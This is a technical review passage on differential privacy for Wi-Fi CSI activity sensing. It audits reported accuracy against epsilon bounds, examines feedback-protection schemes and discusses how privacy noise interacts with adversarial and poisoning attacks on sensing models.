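Differential privacy limits how much the output of a noisy procedure M can depend on one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set E of possible outputs,

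Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The meaning of the guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbouring. Yilmaz and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in exactly one CSI window. Each window produces its own released feature vector, so the guarantee requires any window to be hard to distinguish from any other.

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose the cloud service's software outputs "someone is home" for 20% of the noisy versions of an empty-room window. It can then output the same result for at most about 54% of the noisy versions of any other window, including one with a person walking. This limit holds for any software and any amount of computing power. The δ term raises the limit slightly, here by 10⁻⁵.

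The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the furthest the output can move when one record changes. Feature vectors can be arbitrarily long, so the software first clips them to a maximum length C:

x̄ = x · min(1, C/‖x‖)

Clipping at C = 7.5 shortens a vector of length 10 to 7.5 and leaves a vector of length 6 unchanged. Two clipped vectors are at most 2C = 15 apart, which happens when both have length 7.5 and point in opposite directions.

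The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent normal noise to every value. The textbook formula for its standard deviation is

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

### Putting more noise on less useful features

Yilmaz and colleagues argue that uniform noise is wasteful because some parts of a spectrogram matter more than others for recognising activities. Their method divides the features into blocks and adds less noise to the more useful ones.

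To measure usefulness, the device runs a recognition network on the clean features and calculates how strongly each value affects the network's error. The result is an importance map. If w_b is the total importance of block b, the block's share of the privacy budget is

ε_b = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · w_b^γ / Σ w^γ

where the sum runs over all the blocks. With the default γ = 2, a block that is three times as important as another gets nine times as much of the budget above the minimum. The noise in a block is inversely proportional to ε_b.

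An accounting step then combines the blocks into one guarantee. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant in which the privacy costs of separate releases simply add up. For one Gaussian release, the cost of order α is αΔ²/2σ². The software adds these costs and converts the total into ε by finding the α that minimises

total cost + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The paper describes these steps for the spectrogram, but in its experiments the released data is a learned summary of 256 values per window. For WiMANS, C is 7.5, the 95th percentile of the summaries' vector lengths in the training data. The paper uses "the same total budget per released window" for both uniform and adaptive noise.

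The results on the 5 GHz recordings at ε = 1 look very good:

| | No noise | Uniform noise | Adaptive noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition, macro-F1 | 86.4% | 76.1% | 81.3% | – |
| Identifying the person | 82.5% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 16.7% |
| Identifying the location | 71.2% | 40.2% | 38.9% | 20% |
| Detecting whether a window was in the training data, AUROC | 0.713 | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.5 |

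Adaptive noise apparently lowers macro-F1 by about five points and removes most of an attacker's ability to identify people. At ε = 0.5, macro-F1 is still 78.2% and identification falls to 27.1%. Estimates of body poses and breathing rates were also better with adaptive noise than with uniform noise.

### How much noise ε = 1 requires

These scores are hard to reconcile with the stated guarantee. With Δ = 15, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the textbook formula gives

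σ = 15 × √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 73

The noise vector has 256 values, so its typical length is 73 × √256, or about 1,160. The clipped feature vector has a length of at most 7.5, so the noise is about 155 times as long, or 44 dB stronger.

The textbook formula overestimates the noise needed. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derive an exact calibration that removes at least a third of the noise variance in their experiments. Here it lowers σ to about 56, which still makes the noise about 120 times as long as the features. The Rényi accounting does not help, because with σ = 73 it gives ε = 1.01, almost the same as the textbook formula.

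Noise on this scale leaves very little to recognise. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Gaussian differential privacy, a measure with a single parameter μ, describes the Gaussian mechanism exactly. Here μ is Δ/σ. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains that an attacker's task is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a value came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. With σ = 56, μ is 0.27, and even the best possible test has a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

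Noise added this way does little harm when the output describes many windows. If a device released only the average feature vector of 1,000 windows, changing one window would move the average by at most 0.015. The textbook σ would then be 0.073, and the noise vector would have a length of about 1.2. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about a large dataset much better than a separate release for every three-second window.

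Repeated releases make the problem worse. Someone who stays in the room for an hour appears in 1,200 windows. If each window has the noise for ε = 1, the accounting gives a total ε of about 60 for the hour. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantee covers single windows and that protecting a person may need more noise.

### What any recogniser could achieve

The mismatch does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) treats the privacy guarantee as a limit on false alarms and missed detections, which directly implies a limit on accuracy.

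Take any yes-or-no question about a window, such as whether someone is walking. Let T be the probability that the recogniser answers "yes" when someone is walking, and F the probability that it answers "yes" when nobody is. The guarantee applies to both answers and in both directions, so

T ≤ e^ε F + δ

1 − F ≤ e^ε (1 − T) + δ

The balanced accuracy is A = (T + 1 − F)/2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2A ≤ e^ε(2 − 2A) + 2δ, and therefore

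A ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the limit is 73.1%. It applies to any recogniser network, however it was trained, as long as the network gets its information about the new window only from the noisy features.

F1 also depends on how common the activity is. If the activity appears in a share q of the windows,

F1 = 2qT / (qT + q + (1 − q)F)

If three people each choose one of WiMANS's nine activities at random, a given activity appears in about 30% of windows. With q = 0.3, the highest F1 possible under the guarantee is 0.62, at a true-positive rate T of 0.731 and a false-positive rate F of 0.269. Gaussian noise with σ = 56 lowers this limit to about 0.47, close to the 0.46 scored by a recogniser that always answers "yes". The reported macro-F1 scores are above both limits, at 0.761 with uniform noise and 0.813 with adaptive noise.

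Different activity frequencies would not eliminate the gap. WiMANS recordings have at most five people, so if the nine activities are equally common, each appears in at most five ninths of the windows. Even at that frequency, no recogniser could exceed an F1 of 0.75.

The identification results support the same conclusion. If each window contains one of six equally likely people, the guarantee limits identification accuracy to e^ε/(e^ε + 5). At ε = 1 the limit is 35.2%, but the reported rates are 38.1% and 35.8%. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 24.8%, and the reported rates are again higher, at 30.2% and 27.1%. This evidence is weaker because many WiMANS windows contain several people, and the paper does not explain how it scores those windows.

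*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes how researchers use limits of this kind to audit privacy claims. If a recogniser or attacker does better than the guarantee permits, that is evidence that the guarantee does not hold as stated. By that standard, the reported accuracy is inconsistent with a guarantee of ε = 1 per window.

The privacy guarantee covers everything about a window of data, so it restricts activity recognition as tightly as it restricts identifying people. A small ε per window therefore rules out accurate activity recognition, wherever the noise is added.

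### What else ε could mean

The most likely explanation is that ε applies to something smaller than a whole window. The paper says that its allocation formula does not directly enforce a single ε for the whole release. Suppose the budget of 1 applied to each of the 256 values separately, and each value could vary over a range of 15/16. The textbook σ would then be about 4.5 instead of 73. For an activity present in 30% of windows, an F1 of 0.813 requires a σ below about 6.5, so the reported scores would be possible. But the budgets for the separate values accumulate, so the guarantee for the whole window would have an ε of about 19.

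Alternatively, ε could limit how much one training window affects the network that produces the features. This would fit the membership test, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a window was in the training data. ε would then not limit what a new window's features reveal about the people in it. The fall in identification from 82.5% to 35.8% would still be a useful experimental result, but the privacy guarantee would not cover it.

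Neither reading matches the paper's own description. The noise levels actually used would settle the question, but the paper does not list them.

### Problems with adaptive noise

With the adaptive method, adding more noise to the less useful blocks also does not allow less noise in the useful ones. Clipping limits the length of the whole feature vector, so two windows could differ by the full 15 within a single block. Every block therefore needs a σ of at least 56 to guarantee ε = 1, and uniform noise at that level is already enough.

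Adaptive noise should therefore do no better than correctly calibrated uniform noise, yet the paper reports a gain of 5.2 points. The gain may arise because the privacy accounting treats each block as if it could change by 15, although the blocks cannot all change that much at once. This is safe, but with eight equal blocks it would make uniform noise about 2.8 times as strong as necessary. Moving privacy budget between blocks could then appear to help. Clipping each block separately would create a real trade-off between them.

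The importance map also sets the noise level, and nothing protects the map. The device calculates the map from the private window and, in the main version, its true activity label. Yilmaz and colleagues keep the map on the device, but a recipient can estimate the noise level in each block from the released values.

For example, suppose a block of 32 values has a σ of 50 if someone is walking and 100 if they are sitting. The average squared value would be around 2,500 for walking and 10,000 for sitting. A recipient who checked only this average could tell walking from sitting more than 99% of the time, even if the noise completely hid the features.

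The paper acknowledges this possible leak, limits how much the noise can vary between blocks, and suggests a map based on public information as an option. These limits make the leak smaller, but the standard Gaussian guarantee still assumes that σ does not depend on the private data. The leak is an example of what *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls a "privacy hazard", a pitfall that appears when the mathematics is put into practice.

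The label also creates a practical difficulty, because a device in someone's home would not know the true activity, which the system is meant to identify. If the researchers used true labels to set the noise on test windows, the noise pattern could have helped the recogniser and raised the adaptive score. That effect could not explain the score for uniform noise, which is also too high.

### Protecting channel feedback

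Sensing features are not needed for communication, but beamforming feedback is, so a defence against LeakyBeam has to leave the access point with a usable channel report. Xiao, Chen and colleagues do this with a secret transformation that the access point can undo. The client normally measures the channel H, splits it into

H = UΣV†

and reports V, which tells the access point how to aim its signal. (The dagger means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates.) In the defence, the access point multiplies its training symbols by a random matrix Q that rotates the signal across its antennas without changing the total power. The client then measures HQ and reports Q†V. Only the access point knows Q, so only it can recover V by multiplying the report by Q. It chooses a new Q for every report.

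This defence alters the training symbols in the preamble, as the attacks by Li and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues do, but its purpose is to protect privacy. It reduced LeakyBeam's accuracy from 89.7% to about 51%, and simulations showed almost no effect on packet errors or throughput. However, Q does not change Σ, which describes the strength of each data stream. The feedback includes an average of these strengths, and an eavesdropper could still look for signs of movement in that average.

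*Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* (Seif, Kludze et al., 2026) applies differential privacy to the feedback instead. Wi-Fi describes V as a list of angles, each rounded to a fixed grid. In the paper's basic scheme, the client reports the nearer of the two neighbouring grid values with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise reports the farther one. At ε = 0.1, the client reports the nearer value only 52.5% of the time.

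This privacy guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Seif and colleagues make clear, it applies only to angles within the same grid step. With three bits for a rotation angle, the steps are 11.25° wide. An angle of 5° is reported as either 0° or 11.25°, while 30° is reported as either 22.5° or 33.75°. A single report is enough to tell these two angles apart, so the scheme hides small changes in the channel but not large ones.

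A second scheme gives every grid value some chance of being reported, with a probability that falls by a factor τ for each step away from the true angle. Its guarantee covers all angles, but the beams are less accurate. The guarantee can also be weak. With the paper's illustrative τ of 0.35 and a grid of eight values, two true angles can produce the same report with probabilities that differ by a factor of 0.35⁻⁷, so ε is about 7.3 for one angle in one report. An ε of 1 would need a τ of about 0.87, which spreads the reports over much of the grid.

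The evidence for both schemes comes from simulations. In one set of 1,000 trials, the client had a probability p of replacing each angle with a random nearby grid value, and an eavesdropper tried to classify a person's speed as stationary, walking, jogging or running. The eavesdropper's error rate was 19% without replacement and more than 50% at p = 0.3. At that setting, the average beam still delivered over 75% of the ideal power. At p = 1, the error rate was about 73%, close to the 75% expected from guessing, but the average power fell to 54% of the ideal. The trials varied p rather than ε, so they do not show how well a particular privacy guarantee protects against this eavesdropper.

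Repeated reports weaken privacy more than Seif and colleagues conclude. They consider 10,000 reports in ten seconds and say the total privacy loss remains well controlled because it grows with the square root of the number of reports. But the standard composition formula also has a term that grows in direct proportion to that number. Even with ε = 0.1 per report, 10,000 reports give a total of about 150 for a single angle. Real networks may send far fewer reports. At roughly ten per second, a typical rate in the LeakyBeam tests, the total after ten seconds would be about 6, though it would keep growing for as long as the eavesdropper listened.

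### Optimised changes with no formal guarantee

Another option is to give up the guarantee and design changes that confuse a recognition model. Shankar and Chakraborty, in *Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing*, use this approach against an eavesdropper who works out a receiver's location from its CSI. They search for a change δ (here a change to the CSI, not the privacy parameter) that minimises

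|SNR(H) − SNR(H + δ)| + λ · L(H + δ, Y)

The first term keeps the estimated signal-to-noise ratio close to its original value, so the link can keep using the same modulation. The second term is low when the eavesdropper's model outputs a chosen wrong location Y. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers recorded CSI at 100 positions in a 13.5 × 11 metre area with two ESP32 devices. The eavesdropper's model identified the position 98% of the time on unaltered CSI and 17% of the time on altered CSI. The median location error on altered CSI was about 7 metres, roughly what random guessing would give. The paper gives the median change in signal-to-noise ratio as 1 dB in one place and 1.8 dB in another. Both figures are much smaller than the 44 dB in the WiMANS example, but that number measures something different, which is how far the noise for ε = 1 exceeds the features.

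The method uses the model's output probabilities but not its internal weights, so Shankar and Chakraborty call it black-box. A real eavesdropper would have no reason to share those probabilities, so a defender would probably have to use a substitute model.

They also applied the changes to recorded CSI and did not cover transmission on real Wi-Fi hardware. In their design, the transmitter would filter the whole packet, so a legitimate receiver could still decode it, as with FooLoc.

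The 17% applies only to the model they tested. An eavesdropper who collected altered CSI at known positions could train a new model on it, much as the defenders against WiIntruder retrained their models to detect its perturbations. Unlike differential privacy, this method does nothing to limit a retrained model.

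## Does privacy noise make sensing easier to attack?

Privacy noise could make a sensing system easier to attack because it weakens the signal available to the model, or harder to attack because a model that tolerates noise may also be less sensitive to small perturbations. The most direct evidence is a short stress test by Yilmaz and colleagues on WiMANS. They dropped 5% of the packets at random, added a small jitter to the CSI amplitudes, and computed the released features from the altered data. Macro-F1 fell by 2.1 points without privacy noise and by 1.6 points with adaptive noise at ε = 1.

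Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a weak regulariser, discouraging the model from relying on fine details of its input. They also write that the result "does not constitute a security defense against adaptive adversaries".

### What the stress test measured

The changes were random, so the test does not show what an attacker could do by choosing them. They were also mild. Li and colleagues' radio link lost about 14% of its packets even without an attack, and at WiMANS's packet rate, interpolation fills in scattered losses well. Most of the damage presumably came from the jitter, but the paper does not report how large the jitter was.

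The two falls differ by only half a point, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Over three training runs, the scores on clean data had standard deviations of 0.4 points without noise and 0.5 with it. If the scores on perturbed data varied as much and independently of the clean scores, the difference between the falls would have a standard error of about half a point. Comparing the clean and perturbed scores within each run could reduce that uncertainty, but the paper does not report this.

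The system without privacy noise also remained more accurate under attack. Subtracting the drops in macro-F1 from the paper's main results gives 84.3% without noise and 79.7% with it.

The test also probably describes a system whose noise is too weak to guarantee ε = 1 per window, since the reported accuracy is higher than that guarantee would allow, as calculated earlier. With strong enough noise, accuracy might fall even less, simply because it would already be low.

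### A smaller fall does not prove robustness

A model that reads a single number shows how this happens. The number averages +1 when someone is walking and −1 when they are sitting, with a natural standard deviation of 0.5. The model outputs "walking" if the number is above zero. An attacker shifts every reading by 0.3 towards the wrong side, and privacy noise adds independent Gaussian variation with standard deviation σ. The total spread is then

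s = √(0.5² + σ²)

The accuracy is Φ(1/s) without the attack and Φ(0.7/s) with it, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean.

| Added noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 81.4% | 73.4% | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |

The attack changes the label only for readings within 0.3 of the boundary on the correct side. Moderate noise moves more readings into this strip, so the attack changes more labels. Strong noise spreads the readings so widely that few land in the strip, and many are already on the wrong side. The attack lowers accuracy most, by 8.5 points, when σ is about 0.68.

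With σ = 3, the attack lowers accuracy by fewer points than without noise, but the model is much less accurate both before and after the attack. Accuracy can therefore fall less in a system with privacy noise, as in the WiMANS test, without the system being any safer to rely on. Accuracy under attack is the more useful figure, and in this example it drops with every increase in noise.

Measured in standard deviations, noise shrinks both the margin and the shift an attack causes. The margin is the distance between a typical reading and the boundary, and here it falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.9 and then to 0.3 as noise increases. Arguments that noise makes a system more fragile usually start from this drop. But an attack that shifts readings by 0.3 moves them 0.6 standard deviations without noise and only 0.1 when σ = 3. The smaller margin alone therefore does not determine how much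 damage a given attack will do.

Noise can even raise accuracy under a strong attack. If the attacker shifts the readings by 1.5, past the boundary, accuracy is 15.9% without noise and 43.5% with σ = 3, because the noise sometimes pushes a reading back to the correct side. Even with the noise, accuracy is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### How noise can make predictions more stable

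The one-number model has a single boundary at zero, and no amount of noise is a reason to move it. A deep network, however, may have a boundary very close to a window in some unusual direction, and training on noisy inputs can push that boundary away. This is the best argument that noise helps, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a guarantee of robustness.

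Their method, PixelDP, treats one image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two versions of the image count as neighbours if they differ by a perturbation no longer than a chosen limit L. The network adds noise to the image or to one of its early layers, so each label k receives a random score A_k(x) between 0 and 1. Differential privacy then limits the average score, because for every perturbation α within L,

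E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x + α)] + δ

An attack can therefore reduce the leading label's average score by at most about a factor of e^ε, and raise a rival's by about the same factor. The leading label k must stay ahead if, for every other label i,

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. At those values, if there were only two labels, the leading label would need an average score above 90%.

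The noise reduced image recognition accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 68.3% for L = 0.1 and to 37.7% for L = 1. But it also made the network harder to attack. An optimised attack of length 0.5 reduced the ordinary network to 11% accuracy, while the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. The attack accounted for the noise by averaging its calculations over 20 noise draws at each step, so this is much stronger evidence than a test with random jitter. Randomised smoothing, described earlier, is a later version of the same idea.

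Privacy noise on released features does not automatically bring this benefit. PixelDP estimates the average score by running the network on many noise draws, typically about 300 to certify a prediction, but a device that releases private features gives the recipient only one draw per window. Releasing 300 draws would remove most of the privacy. With the correctly calibrated noise from the WiMANS example (σ = 56), the best test for distinguishing two windows would improve from about 55% balanced accuracy to 99%. PixelDP avoids this conflict because it uses the mathematics of privacy only for robustness, not to keep the image private.

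The network also has to train with the noise. When Lecuyer and colleagues removed it during training, certified accuracy was close to zero. A cloud service that trains on noisy features would meet this condition, but one that applies an existing model to them would not.

### The same limit applies to attackers and to accuracy

The guarantee on a released window does imply something about attacks. Suppose an attacker changes a window before the device adds noise. The original and the altered window are neighbours under the definition Yilmaz and colleagues use, however large the change. Let p be the probability that the model outputs "fall" for the original window and p′ the probability for the altered one. The inequalities that limited accuracy earlier apply to p and p′ as well, and together they give the largest possible change in probability:

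|p′ − p| ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

This limit holds whether an attack causes packet loss, alters the preamble, adds interference or replaces the whole window, even if the attacker knows the model completely. At ε = 1, the limit is about 46 percentage points. If a model classifies 60% of the noisy versions of a window as a fall, it must still classify at least 22% of them as a fall after any attack.

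However, that model must also report a fall at least 22% of the time when the person is sitting quietly, because a sitting window is a neighbour of the falling one too. To recognise activities, the model has to respond differently to different windows, and an attacker who can replace one window with another exploits exactly this difference. The limit on the attacker's influence therefore fixes the limit on balanced accuracy derived earlier:

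| ε per window | Largest change an attacker can cause | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 points | 62% |
| 1 | 46 points | 73% |
| 2 | 76 points | 88% |
| 3 | 91 points | 95% |

The accuracy reported for WiMANS shows that a useful model could get little protection from this limit. If an activity is present in 30% of windows, a model with an F1 of 0.813 must output that activity at least 68 percentage points more often when it is present than when it is absent. An attacker who replaced windows containing the activity with windows without it would therefore lower the probability of that output by at least 68 points on average. A true ε = 1 would limit the drop to 46 points.

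The guarantee is stronger against attacks that move the features only a little. If Gaussian noise is calibrated to a distance of 15, the effective ε is about 0.1 for an attack that moves the feature vector by 1.5. Under that attack, the model that reported a fall 60% of the time would still report one at least 56% of the time.

Even a weak radio signal might move the features by a large amount, though. PixelDP restricts the layers before the noise so that a small change in the pixels can cause only a small change in those layers' output. Yilmaz and colleagues clip the feature vector's length but do not restrict the network that produces it. A small, well-chosen change to the CSI could reverse a vector of length 7.5, moving it by the full 15.

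All these limits also assume that the attacker cannot influence the noise level. Adaptive noise breaks this assumption because the device calculates its importance map from the window that the attacker has altered.

### When the attacker acts after the noise

Radio attacks happen before the device adds privacy noise. Someone who intercepts the features on their way to the cloud attacks after the noise is added, as does malware that can read the noise on the device. Such an attacker can replace the noisy vector with any vector that produces the desired label, which can raise the probability of that label from zero to one, whatever ε is, because no fresh noise follows the attack.

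The noise may also help hide the change. *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) considers a monitor that raises an alarm when a sensor reading looks abnormal. Once privacy noise is added, the monitor has to tolerate larger deviations to avoid too many false alarms. An attacker can use this extra tolerance to send false readings undetected.

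They look for the distribution of false readings with the highest mean that still resembles the normal readings. The measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If f₀ is the normal distribution of readings y, the best attack has the form

f(y) ∝ f₀(y) · e^(y/κ)

This gives more weight to high readings, and the attacker chooses κ so that the divergence equals a limit γ. If f₀ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the attack keeps the same bell curve and moves its centre by

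√(2γ) · σ

Doubling the noise therefore doubles the shift an attacker can hide. With γ = 0.02, the shift is 0.2σ, and the best possible test of a single reading has a balanced accuracy of only 54%. At σ = 56, the shift is about 11, which is longer than any clipped feature vector in the WiMANS example.

Giraldo and colleagues tested the attack on recorded traffic data from a California motorway. Their attacker controlled 15 of 27 road sensors for two hours and tried to create a false traffic jam without noticeably increasing the number of alarms. Without privacy noise, the attacker could add 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane to the estimated density. With Gaussian noise at ε = 0.4, the attacker could add 38.3. The noise had a standard deviation of 1,406, but the paper's own formula gives about 2,240 for these settings. Noise at the stated privacy level would therefore have made the attack even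 easier to hide.

Part of this effect came from the simple alarm rule, which checked only the size of each deviation. A defender knows the exact distribution of the privacy noise and can use it to detect attacks. Giraldo and colleagues built a detector that compares how likely each reading is under normal noise and under the best attack, then adds up the evidence over time. With this detector, the attack that had produced a false traffic jam at one sensor produced only slight congestion. The noise still helped hide the attack, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

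Repetition also makes attacks on Wi-Fi sensing easier to detect. A shift of 0.2σ is almost undetectable in one window, but if it points in the same direction in 300 three-second windows (15 minutes of recording), the best test detects it with a balanced accuracy of about 96%. This assumes that the defender knows the direction and the normal average, and that the noise is much larger than the natural variation. Repetition doesn't help the defender if the attacker needs to change only one window, such as the one that contains a fall.

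For radio attacks, the device can also check the CSI before it adds noise. A detector such as NoiFi would struggle to find an optimised pattern in heavily noisy features in the cloud, but privacy noise would not affect it if it ran on the clean data on the device.

Later work finds the same problem in other systems. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) extends the theory by treating the data before and after an attack as neighbouring datasets. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to its weights. Several defences measure the distances and angles between updates to find malicious ones. Without privacy noise, malicious and benign updates formed clearly different patterns, but the patterns overlapped substantially when the attackers added the same noise as everyone else. When attackers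 left out the noise, their updates stayed closely aligned with one another, which a defence could in principle detect.

### When the attacker controls many windows or devices

The limit for a single window weakens when a decision depends on many windows, such as whether anyone was home during the evening. With σ = 56, an attacker who replaces one window can change the probability of any decision by at most 10.7 percentage points. The limit rises to 33 points if the attacker replaces all ten windows behind a decision, and to 98 points with 300 windows. The accuracy of a system that is not under attack also rises with the number of windows, for the same reason.

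Controlling many devices gives an attacker a different advantage. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) study systems in which each device adds noise to its own data before sending it. Their simplest example is randomised response. Each device has a true answer of +1 or −1, which it sends with probability (1 + r)/2; otherwise it sends the opposite. This gives a privacy budget of about 2r. The average message is r times the true answer, so the server must divide the average by r to restore the scale.

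That division also magnifies false messages. Among n devices, an attacker who turns m messages from −1 to +1 raises the estimated mean by

2m/(rn)

Suppose 100,000 homes report whether they are occupied, with r = 0.1, and an attacker controls the devices in 1,000 empty homes. If these devices lie about occupancy but randomise their answers correctly, the estimated share of occupied homes rises by one percentage point on average. If they always send +1, it rises by 5.5 points. The ordinary random error is about 1.6 points, so only the second attack has an effect clearly larger than the error.

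Cheu and colleagues prove that any private protocol of this kind, not just randomised response, is similarly vulnerable when it estimates an average from a single message per device, without further exchanges. When a protocol estimates how often each of d possible answers occurs, manipulated messages can do roughly √d/ε times as much damage as lies about the data. The researchers recommend checking that devices randomise correctly, or using cryptographic methods that need less noise on each device.

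This is the strongest theoretical result supporting the claim that privacy noise makes manipulation easier, but it concerns statistics collected from many devices, where the server must amplify a weak signal to get an unbiased estimate. A model that labels one window from one home does not combine messages in this way, so the theorem does not predict how the model would respond to an altered preamble.

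The damage also depends on the protocol's design, not just its privacy budget (ε). In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that estimate how many users have values within a given range. Each fake user had 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one, and a common step for making the estimates consistent amplified the attack. *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2025) reports that adjusting a protocol's parameters can make it less vulnerable to fake data without changing ε.

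### Noise during training is a different case

Much of the research on privacy and adversarial attacks concerns noise added during training. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) uses this noise to protect the people in a training set. At each training step, it clips each example's contribution to the weight update to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. The trained network has fixed weights and receives inputs without added noise, so an attacker does not face fresh noise in every window.

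Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the perturbation length needed to fool each network on every test image. A lower figure means a less robust network:

| Training | LeNet | Custom network |
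|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Private training usually reduced robustness, sometimes drastically. The middle two rows have the same formal privacy guarantee, which depends on σ and not on the clipping length C. Yet for the custom network, one of these settings was slightly more robust than ordinary training and the other was much less robust. In this comparison, the clipping length mattered more than the privacy guarantee.

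The study also found that some private versions of the custom network looked more robust than they were. Projected gradient descent stopped improving before it had fooled them on every image. But with σ = 2 and C = 10, an attack that used only the output labels succeeded 98.3% of the time at a perturbation length of 1, compared with 19.1% against the network trained without privacy. Boenisch and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients become useless to the attacker although nearby adversarial inputs still exist. Random packet drop and jitter could also miss a weakness this large, since even an optimised attack can.

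Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer an explanation for the loss of robustness. They analyse a simplified convolutional network and show that it can learn irrelevant patterns from the random training noise, which an attacker can then exploit. The harm depends on how strong the useful features are relative to the noise, so the harm is greatest for examples with weak features. Their theory assumes that an input contains one useful part and one noise part, which is a crude description of a CSI window.

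Zhang and Bu show that privately trained models can also be robust, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). DP-SGD can support a defence against attackers who tamper with the training data, because it limits each example's influence on the trained network. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to give guarantees against attackers who alter both the training data and the inputs at prediction time. Its experiments use images, and a Wi-Fi version would need a limit on how far a radio attack can change the CSI.
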